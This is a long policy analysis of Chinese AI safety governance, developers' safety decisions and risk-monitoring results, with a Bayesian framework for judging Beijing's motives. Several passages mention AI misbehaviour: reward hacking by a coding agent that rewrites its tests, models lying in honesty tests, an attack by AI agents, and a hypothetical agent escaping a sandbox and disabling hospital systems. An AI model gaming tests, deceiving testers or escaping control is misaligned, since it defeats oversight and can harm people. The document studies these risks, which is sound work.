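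The CAC has the most usable power, because generative AI services need its clearance. It specializes in information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security, and the industry ministry handles technical standards. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on AI abroad but, in the Asia Society's view, can't assess models itself. Most of the people who can assess models work at CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zeng Yi's institute. CnAISDA is a network that links several of these institutions and does no testing itself.

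If the Shanghai laboratory found that a company's new model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, it could tell the company, publish the result or write to the CAC. The CAC could refuse to register the model as a public service. But no published rule defines a bad result on this subject, and the company could still release the weights, which the current rules exempt. The one advantage of the Chinese system here is that a warning the CAC took seriously would probably reach the leadership quickly. The Asia Society expects this because Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office, also has a senior role in the Party commission above the CAC.

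Testing AI models for weapons risks also requires secret knowledge of which details of a bomb or a pathogen are dangerous. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. The Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutes have comparable arrangements with biosecurity experts or the police. The Chinese army or security services may well run such tests secretly, so this finding applies only to what is publicly visible.

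The American system has many of the same faults. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main government tester of advanced models, can't block a release, and its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the most capable models. Compliance is also voluntary, the order is mainly about cyberattacks, and the test that decides which models it covers is classified. Around the same time, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

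When Washington used compulsion, it relied on trade law, as Beijing now proposes to do. An order under the export regulations barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, on the grounds that adversaries might get past its safeguards. Neither government, then, has a public rule that would stop one of its own companies from building a model with dangerous abilities. The United States is ahead in testing and China in compulsory checks, though China's checks are mostly for things other than dangerous abilities.

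NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allow help with developing cyber exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. Wang's complaint about technological hegemony on 1 September included countries that publish misleading test reports on AI models to discredit others, though Wang named no agency. The best reply would be a Chinese test of the same model on the same abilities, with public results. CAICT's new benchmark already has a section for those abilities.

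## What Chinese AI developers do about the same risks

CAICT, which built that benchmark, also works closely with the AI Industry Alliance, the trade body behind the broadest safety promise Chinese AI companies have made. On 24 December 2024, 17 firms endorsed its AI Safety Commitments, among them DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. According to Concordia AI, the signatories made six pledges:

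- to fund dedicated safety teams
- to test models rigorously, for instance by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- to strengthen data security
- to secure the software and hardware that AI runs on
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- to research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

None of the pledges covers what a company should do when a test goes badly. Concordia AI points out that the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which three Chinese firms signed, put more emphasis on defining thresholds. CAICT asked the pledges' signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, so it knew about the threshold method.

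The companies signed three months after TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework. The timing is weak evidence that TC260 prompted them to sign, because CAICT and TC260 answer to different agencies.

### The missing policies

Developers outside China were turning such promises into published policies. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* said that the number of companies with a frontier safety framework had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. None of the twelve companies on METR's 2025 list was Chinese. The two lists may not match exactly, but probably no leading Chinese developer, including the three that signed in Seoul, had published such a policy by late 2025.

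Among Chinese developers, Z.ai came closest to a safety policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade AI companies for an American nonprofit, credited Z.ai and Elon Musk's xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk. The reviewers still found that companies' disclosures neglected key categories of risk. Describing tests also doesn't commit a company to act on a bad result, as a policy would.

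Four developments in 2026 went beyond disclosure, but each was a decision about a single model, team or training problem, not a policy with thresholds set in advance.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In that time it would test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments.

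Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on practice hacking tasks. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real vulnerabilities, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested.

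Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The precedent is a mild one, because the two-week delay gives defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws before attackers have the same tool, but Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the model after that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

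Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests that it expected to publish the weights whatever it found. Under an if-then commitment, the test results would have determined whether it published them. The weights are now on Hugging Face, where the user GrizzlyBear5678 complains in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* of sometimes getting nothing done. The complaint suggests that the safeguards restrict ordinary users, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could remove them.

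The Jamestown Foundation cites an early July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. The talks could have made Z.ai more careful, but they don't explain this decision well, because a company worried about leaking technology wouldn't publish it two weeks later.

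Z.ai also had commercial reasons. On launch day it claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The warning that its product is almost too powerful to release may be true, but it is also good advertising for a company trying to sell security.

### Moonshot removes the hacking data

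Moonshot did nearly the opposite of Z.ai. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data while keeping the model's general coding skills. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot filtered the text used midway through training and took vulnerability research out of the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and learns from its score.

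The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The article notes that nobody has verified these figures independently. The filtered model failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it.

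Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to a capability threshold than Z.ai's delay, because it limits a dangerous ability before release. But the limit is relative to what other models can do. If the frontier includes closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, Moonshot could give everyone a hacking ability that Anthropic restricts to vetted customers, and the limit would rise whenever an American rival advanced the frontier.

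Moonshot's filtering resembles TC260's advice to keep weapons data out of training, but Moonshot removed hacking data. The press accounts don't connect the two, though they mention the draft export controls that the Chinese government had published eight days earlier. Moonshot must have filtered its data well before the draft came out, but it might have known what was coming, since the ministries had been consulting companies for months.

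Foreign pressure fits the dates better. In July the British and American testing institutes assessed the previous model while its open release was still pending (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports their finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot was also raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion, with a possible Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to Bloomberg reports cited in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). A company seeking investors would not want its model to be used in a famous cyberattack. Moonshot has named neither the foreign tests nor its investors as the reason.

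### ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, told its staff in October 2026 that it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. The department takes over the existing Responsible AI team and some staff who worked on chat models. It will work on agent safety and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will also write rules for models' behaviour, run safety evaluations and work with outside testers.

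ByteDance's Seed planned to hire ten researchers at first for its AI safety department, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California (IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*). That is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, but Seed also promised it computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams (The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*). If Seed keeps that promise, it will spend far more on the department than the salaries alone.

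Chinese media described Seed as the country's first frontier laboratory with a separate department for this work, and said that others had mostly left it to company-wide compliance teams. Companies had promised dedicated safety teams in the 2024 commitments, almost two years earlier, but most had apparently either counted their compliance staff as those teams or not set them up.

Seed gave a commercial reason, arguing that as models become more capable and autonomous, safety and alignment determine whether companies can use them on a large scale. A customer won't let an agent handle its accounts if the agent might exceed its instructions. This reason explains safety work on agents better than work on pathogens, since refusing to discuss pathogens attracts few customers. The department's remit on weapons is therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophe than its work on agents, though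 Seed may have copied that remit from American laboratories.

Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking in October 2026. Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. TC260 lists similar rule-breaking in 3.0. But a coding agent that fakes its results is also a bad product, so DeepSeek would want to fix it even if nobody there had thought about loss of control.

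The table sets out what is known about the causes of each decision.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Framework or regulator | Commercial interest | Foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3 | The model's hacking ability | Talks with the ministry in July, no documented link | Publicity for its security work | Possible, as Washington was considering rules on open models |
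| Moonshot filters K3.1 Pro | Avoiding new extremes of hacking ability in open models | Draft export controls, no documented link | Fundraising and a possible listing | Critical British and American tests, no documented link |
| ByteDance's department | Safety decides whether models can be used at scale | None documented | Documented | None documented |
| DeepSeek on reward hacking | Not established | Not established | Likely, since it improves agents | Not established |

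The press accounts of the first three decisions don't mention the framework as a reason. A Chinese company following official guidance would probably have advertised it, so the omission is some evidence that the framework didn't cause these decisions. It could still have had an indirect influence, for instance if a safety team used it to persuade managers. The clearest case of companies acting because of the state in this period was export paperwork. In October MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some of its models with the commerce ministry under the export rules, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

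### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how their models behave. Concordia AI tests the models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It assessed cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

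The platform uses two kinds of public test. One kind measures dangerous abilities and the other measures safeguards, and each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score. The models that worry Concordia AI most are those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. A Risk Index for each of the four areas then makes it possible to follow the trend. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives these results, among others:

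| Test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Solving hacking challenges | The best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting biological lab protocols | Four models outperformed human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of getting around safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60 |
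| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

The second and third rows are a worrying pair, since some models were expert troubleshooters and most did not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

Over the year, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This running maximum can never fall, and one badly protected model is enough to raise it, so trends within model families are more informative. The GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the risk from Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Grok, an American family, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. The two safest families were American, but the riskier ones came from both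 countries.

The loss-of-control results warrant more caution than the others. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model can lie in a test without being able to escape human control.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss of control had stagnated. The difference makes sense because developers can improve misuse safeguards by training a model to refuse more requests, which Chinese companies have done for years because of content control, but they have no comparable routine for making a model honest. The platform also covers American developers, who have the same difficulty without the same censorship rules, so the finding is weaker support for the repackaging reading than it first appears.

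Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The largest rise in the first report had been 50% in a year. Some of the increase may come from changes in the platform, since a new version can use harder tests or a different scale. Crossing the threshold has no legal consequence in China, and Concordia AI can't make a developer respond to the result.

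### Giving the models away

Chinese developers' open-weight releases are the hardest fact to explain if China's leaders sincerely fear catastrophic misuse. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that officials found the risks of recent releases such as Kimi K3 tolerable, since they could have blocked those models. He adds that Xi Jinping's July speech, which many took as an endorsement of open weights, also called for AI to be secure and controllable. He thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

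Most Chinese arguments for open weights are unrelated to safety. The main one is a shortage of computing power. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China has 5% of America's computing power. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand overwhelmed its computers (Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it.

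Trust is another reason for releasing open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that Americans won't accept a Chinese company's online service, so the company has to be open to get into that market. Chinese government, financial and military users have a similar reason to want the weights, because they can run a model offline on secret data without depending on a supplier who might cut them off. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, hopes that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept their technical standards and governance norms.

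These benefits explain why a worried government might still allow open release, but they don't reduce the danger. Three other arguments do address it.

The first argument is that open models help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 because American models had refused due to their guardrails. The argument is strong for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same skills. It is far weaker for biology, because hospitals can't fix vulnerabilities in patients the way defenders can patch software.

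A senior engineer at Zhipu made the second argument, that few people have the computers to run such large models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This may be right about a hostile state, but a terrorist who wants coaching on a pathogen needs only one conversation at a time and doesn't need to own the hardware. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has terms for companies that sell access to the model as a service. Z.ai has also released a smaller version of GLM-5.3 under a very permissive licence.

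The third argument is that China trails the United States in AI. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces some unexpected danger, the Americans will probably meet it first, which would give Beijing time to block Chinese releases. This depends on the danger appearing within China's lag, which people in Silicon Valley estimate at about six months, and on American companies disclosing it. By Z.ai's own scores, the lag in hacking has nearly disappeared. Beijing also can't recall models that have already been released.

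Webster suggests that officials may regard lesser measures, such as filtered training data and refusals, as good enough. Moonshot's treatment of K3.1 Pro fits this explanation well. People who sincerely fear a risk may still choose a modest precaution, but we would expect them to choose a stricter one more often if they were very afraid. Open release is therefore evidence against strong concern among those who decide, but the experts who write TC260's documents may still be strongly concerned.

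Companies also keep models closed for reasons that need not involve safety. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 for its own online service, which Webster thinks was probably a business decision. With Qwen 3.8, it returned to publishing the weights of its best models while seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

Chinese scholars also make the main objection to open weights, which is that a release can't be undone. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised it in May at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

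Huang Li, whose research has state funding, proposes a list of models that developers may not open-source. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find system vulnerabilities. Taken literally, the second condition would have barred the open release of GLM-5.3 and probably most good coding models, since coding involves finding bugs. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggests three tiers instead. Basic models would need only a filing, frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls, and core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed. The tiers would help prevent catastrophic misuse only if the assessment tested for dangerous abilities rather than for how much technology China was giving away.

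## Which observations would tell the readings apart

Most of the evidence so far fits two or three of the readings about equally well. To identify evidence that would distinguish them, it helps to treat each reading as a claim about the main reason for the framework's passages on catastrophic risk. Fear, diplomacy and bureaucratic habit may all have contributed, but at most one was the main reason. The main reason could also be something else, such as the CAC's wish to stay influential without new laws, which Geopolitechs suggested. The calculations below leave out such alternatives, so they only rank the three readings against one another.

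### A worked example with invented figures

Imagine an analyst who can't choose between the readings and gives each a probability of one third. When she learns something new, she estimates how likely it would have been under each reading, multiplies that by the reading's starting probability, and rescales the three results so that they add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(R_i \mid E)=\frac{P(E \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid R_j)\,P(R_j)}$$

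where $R_i$ is a reading and $E$ is the evidence. All the likelihoods below are invented. They show how the reasoning works and don't measure anything.

TC260's official English translation barely helps to tell the readings apart, although it looks like something a government courting foreigners would produce. Foreign companies in China need a translation, so the committee would probably have published one whether it was worried about AI risks (0.9) or restating old policy (0.9). It would have been slightly more likely to do so if it was writing for diplomats (0.95). An analyst who starts with a probability of one third for each reading therefore ends at about 33% for concern, 35% for positioning and 33% for repackaging.

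Suppose she starts again from one third for each reading and learns that a Chinese regulator has withheld a model because it failed an official test for dangerous abilities. That would be unusual under any reading, so she gives it a probability of 0.3 under concern and 0.05 under each of the others. Her probabilities become 75% for concern and 12.5% each for positioning and repackaging. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 0.03, 0.005 and 0.005 would give the same result. This helps because nobody knows how often a Chinese regulator would do this, but people can argue sensibly about whether it is six times as likely under concern as under the other readings.

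They might well disagree, and the answer moves when they do:

| What changes | Concern | Positioning | Repackaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Under concern the likelihood is only 0.15, because even worried leaders put development first | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Under positioning it is 0.15, because Beijing wants a showpiece before a summit | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Under repackaging it is 0.2, because the model failed on hacking, which cyber regulators always cared about | 55% | 9% | 36% |
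| The analyst starts as a sceptic, with concern at 10% and the others at 45% each | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The concern reading comes out ahead in every row, but by very different margins. A cybersecurity regulator's response to a model that fails a test on pathogens would be more informative than its response to one that fails a test on cyberattacks, because it has long had a reason to act on cyberattacks.

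The analyst also has to avoid counting one fact twice. If Beijing adopts a rule that failing models must stay off the market, and a model then fails and is kept off, the second event mostly follows from the first. Treating them as independent evidence, each six times as likely under the concern reading, would raise her estimate from 33% to about 95%, which is far too confident.

### Eight possible observations

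The table applies the same method to possible events over the next two years or so. The likelihoods are again guesses, and readers who disagree with one can put in their own.

| Observation | Concern | Positioning | Repackaging | Concern goes from 33% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mandatory standard fails models that help with weapons or deceive their testers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% |
| An official capability threshold delays a release | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 75% |
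| The state funds an evaluator that tests models for dangerous abilities | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Beijing shares testing methods with Washington | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42% |
| Beijing reports a Chinese laboratory's incident to another government | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 57% |
| Internal Party documents, if any come to light, treat the dangers as a problem to solve | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% |
| The passages stay in the framework after diplomacy sours | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 41% |
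| Regulators punish a company over a dangerous ability or an escape, with no content violation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 55% |

The mandatory standard on AI agents is the closest real case for the first row. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the national standards agency approved the project in July. The CAC is in charge, and the lead drafters are China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and CNCERT-CC, the emergency response centre that organised version 2.0 of the framework. The standard covers agents offered to the public and should give regulators a legal basis for market access and testing. The risks it addresses include leaks, misused tools, uncontrolled permissions and "deviation of intent" (意图偏离).

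Three of those four are familiar security problems, so the one to watch is deviation of intent, which can happen without an intruder. Xinhua's article also describes the project as a way to gain influence over international rules on agents, so even a compulsory domestic standard can have a diplomatic purpose. The table therefore gives positioning 0.1 rather than a value near zero.

China can move quickly towards binding rules on other subjects. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethics of humanoid robots and allowed a week for comments. According to IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), robots would have to keep reminding people that they are robots, and users could switch off a robot's emotional mode with one button. TC260 first warned about AI and weapons in 2024, and the longer China goes without a compulsory weapons test, the harder it is to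 blame slow procedure.

A delayed release can have causes unrelated to safety. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes talks since June 2026 on restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable ones in China. If Beijing stopped a company from publishing a model's weights but let it sell the same model to every business in China, the most likely motive would be strategic advantage. Withholding the model from Chinese customers too would be much better evidence that Beijing feared the model was dangerous.

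The evaluator has to test models, and an institution with "evaluation" in its name may not do so. In June 2026 a state body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (2026), set out in *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* how companies can qualify as providers of AI security services. The scheme could eventually produce people who can test a frontier model, but for now it certifies firms and doesn't measure any model's abilities. An evaluator's access matters as much as its funding. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. The table's figure would need to be higher for a state institute with that kind of access, and lower for a well-funded one that mainly attends conferences.

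Washington and Beijing were still setting up their incident channel in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Creating a channel is much easier for Beijing than using it to admit that a Chinese model had broken into someone's network, so the table separates sharing methods from reporting incidents.

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, an American institute can check the company's test results without having to trust it. The institute can run the same test on the same model and compare the scores. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, doubts that any Chinese commitment can be checked. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is probably right about a promise to slow down, since a laboratory could train a model in secret, but he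 is too pessimistic about test results.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive, but outsiders may never see them. The nearest substitute is writing in Chinese for Chinese officials and scholars. One example is a 2025 paper by Weng Chunlu, then a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* argued that experts wrongly treat AI like an ordinary social risk, and cited Chernobyl as a warning of what an AI accident could be. It called for safety thresholds, worst-case plans and systems with spare capacity to absorb failures. One student's paper is not the Party's view, but it was not written to impress foreign governments, and it includes the thresholds that TC260 leaves out.

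The test of worsening diplomacy has already happened once, at least in a mild form. The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society says the channel did not survive the change of American administration. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports a two-year halt in official talks. TC260 released version 2.0 during that gap, in September 2025, and kept and expanded both passages on catastrophic risk. If the passages had been only an offer to Washington, the drafters would have had little reason to expand them then.

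But China had other foreign audiences at the time. Concordia AI reported in 2025 that Xi and a vice foreign minister were promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization at international meetings. If that raises the likelihood of the evidence under the positioning reading from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of the concern reading ends at 36%, barely above where it started. A harder test would be a period when Beijing had both fallen out with the United States and given up on the new organisation, but no such period is in sight.

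Enforcing a rule unrelated to content may still be a continuation of old policy. In November the industry ministry set rules for phones and other devices with built-in agents. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) explains that such devices must pass compatibility and fraud-risk tests before they can connect to the network, and that companies must submit a plan to the ministry before they push an agent upgrade to existing devices. These are real checks before release, with expert review, and they are unrelated to political speech. But telecoms regulators have long dealt with fraud and network access, so the rules fit repackaging at least as well as concern about AI. A penalty for hiding a model's escape from a test, for example, would better separate the two readings, because only someone worried about AI itself would punish that.

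### What misleads

Secrecy is the hardest problem, because governments are likely to be most secretive about the risks that concern them most. A government that seriously feared AI-designed pathogens would not publish the questions it used to test models for this risk, or name the model that answered them best. It would give the work to a military or security laboratory, and to outsiders it would look much like a government that had done nothing.

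Signs of convergence can also mislead. On 4 November the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a pact on AI agents at the World Internet Conference. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), the twenty signatories promised risk assessments, live monitoring and an automatic cut-off for abnormal behaviour. Each measure could restrain an agent that disobeys its operators. But the pact relies on self-discipline, so a company could sign it and change nothing without penalty. A record of a cut-off stopping an agent, with an explanation of what the agent had been doing, would be better evidence of convergence.

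Two years without a report of a model being withheld for dangerous abilities would be only weak evidence against the concern reading. With the worked example's figures, the chance of hearing no such report is 0.7 under the concern reading and 0.95 under each of the others, so the probability of the concern reading falls from 33% to 27%. If half of all such decisions would have stayed secret anyway, it falls only to 30%.

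The same caution applies to companies. According to The Korea Times, Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year. The other five may have tested their models without publishing the results, and American officials reportedly told their own government's testers to stop publishing for a while. A lack of published results is stronger evidence that none exist when publishing would be useful, for instance if Chinese officials had a good test of their own that could answer the foreign reports they call misleading.

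### The same text, only in Chinese

Suppose TC260 had published version 3.0 only in Chinese, with the same wording. By the invented figures above, the chance of this is 0.1 under concern, 0.05 under positioning and 0.1 under repackaging, so the analyst's probabilities would become 40%, 20% and 40%. She would consider positioning less likely but still have no basis for choosing between the other two. The text's weak remedies would be the same with or without an English version.

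Even the fall in the probability of the positioning reading might be too large. Foreign specialists translate Chinese AI documents within days, and Chinese diplomats know this. A passage meant for officials in Washington would reach them without an official translation, and it might seem more sincere because it appeared to be written for Chinese readers.

The English text offers weak evidence of how much it mattered to TC260. It takes up well over half of the published file, from page 49 onwards. But in the contents list alone, TC260 misspells "management" and calls the same group of risks "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in another. TC260 would probably have proofread a text meant mainly for foreign governments more carefully, so these errors are a little more likely if the English version was an afterthought, though plenty of important documents contain typos.

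A better test is to compare the Chinese and English versions of the same document. The founding statement of the safety association CnAISDA promised "thresholds" in English but only early warning in Chinese, which is what we would expect if the positioning reading is right. A capability threshold in both versions of the next framework would make that reading less likely, while a threshold only in the English version would be the best evidence for it yet.

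### A serious accident inside China

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent under test at a Chinese laboratory escapes a badly configured sandbox and disables the records systems of forty hospitals for two days. Some patients die. At first, only the laboratory and a few officials know that the agent caused the outage.

Outsiders would learn very little in the first week. Beijing would probably close itself off, as Kendra Schaefer predicted on the Trivium China Podcast, and a frightened government might do so as readily as an indifferent one. The authorities would also want to prevent panic and to avoid telling hostile hackers which hospitals were vulnerable.

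The government's actions over the following year would be more useful evidence. If the repackaging reading is right, the CAC would treat the accident as a cybersecurity failure, fine the laboratory, and order tighter permissions, more logging and a national emergency drill. If the positioning reading is right, Chinese diplomats might call for global cooperation on runaway AI while the rules for Chinese developers stayed roughly the same. A government that was really afraid would test whether other laboratories' models could do the same thing and hold back the ones that could. If the model's weights were already public, it would also have a reason to warn foreign governments, even though that would mean admitting what had happened.

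Losing the records of forty hospitals would frighten even people who had never thought about AI safety, so strict rules in 2028 would show that China's leaders were worried then, but not that the drafters were worried in 2024. The speed of the response might help show whether they were. If the CAC produced a workable test for escaping agents within three weeks, somebody must have been preparing it beforehand. If it took eighteen months to invite proposals, the accident probably prompted the rules.

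### Events to watch

OhmyNews describes a chain that runs from the framework to national standards, then to detailed rules for each sector, and finally to companies' own grading. The grading standard is therefore the first point at which a vague principle could become a measurable duty. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards specified in advance. TC260's five levels could meet that definition if the standard attaches fixed safeguards to each.

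| When | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Due on 27 November 2026 | US–China dialogue on AI | An agreed definition of an incident, or named tests that both sides will run |
| No date set; comments closed on 15 November 2026 | Final export controls on AI | Whether an ability that bars a model from export also brings duties for its developer at home |
| No date set; in drafting since July 2026 | Mandatory standard on AI agents | A test for deviation of intent, with a failing grade |
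| No date set; TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 | National standard for grading AI risks | Whether dangerous abilities can raise a model's grade before it has any users |
| No date set; officials promised faster work on 3 November 2026 | New AI legislation | Whether it covers models before release, and who receives incident reports |
| July 2027, if Concordia AI keeps to its usual month | *State of AI Safety in China* | Whether more than five of ten leading developers publish safety results |
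| September 2027, if TC260 keeps to Cybersecurity Week | Next version of the framework | Whether the catastrophic passages stay, and whether any test result stops a release |

The legislation could matter most. The Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* (Báo Mới) says that Wang Ruomeng of China's state planning agency promised safety standards covering AI models from development to use. He said that developers and operators should be open about hazards, incidents and security flaws. He also promised transition periods for companies and continued support for open models in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. If a draft law appears, its clause on open-weight models should be checked first, because current rules exempt these models and a terrorist would most likely use one.
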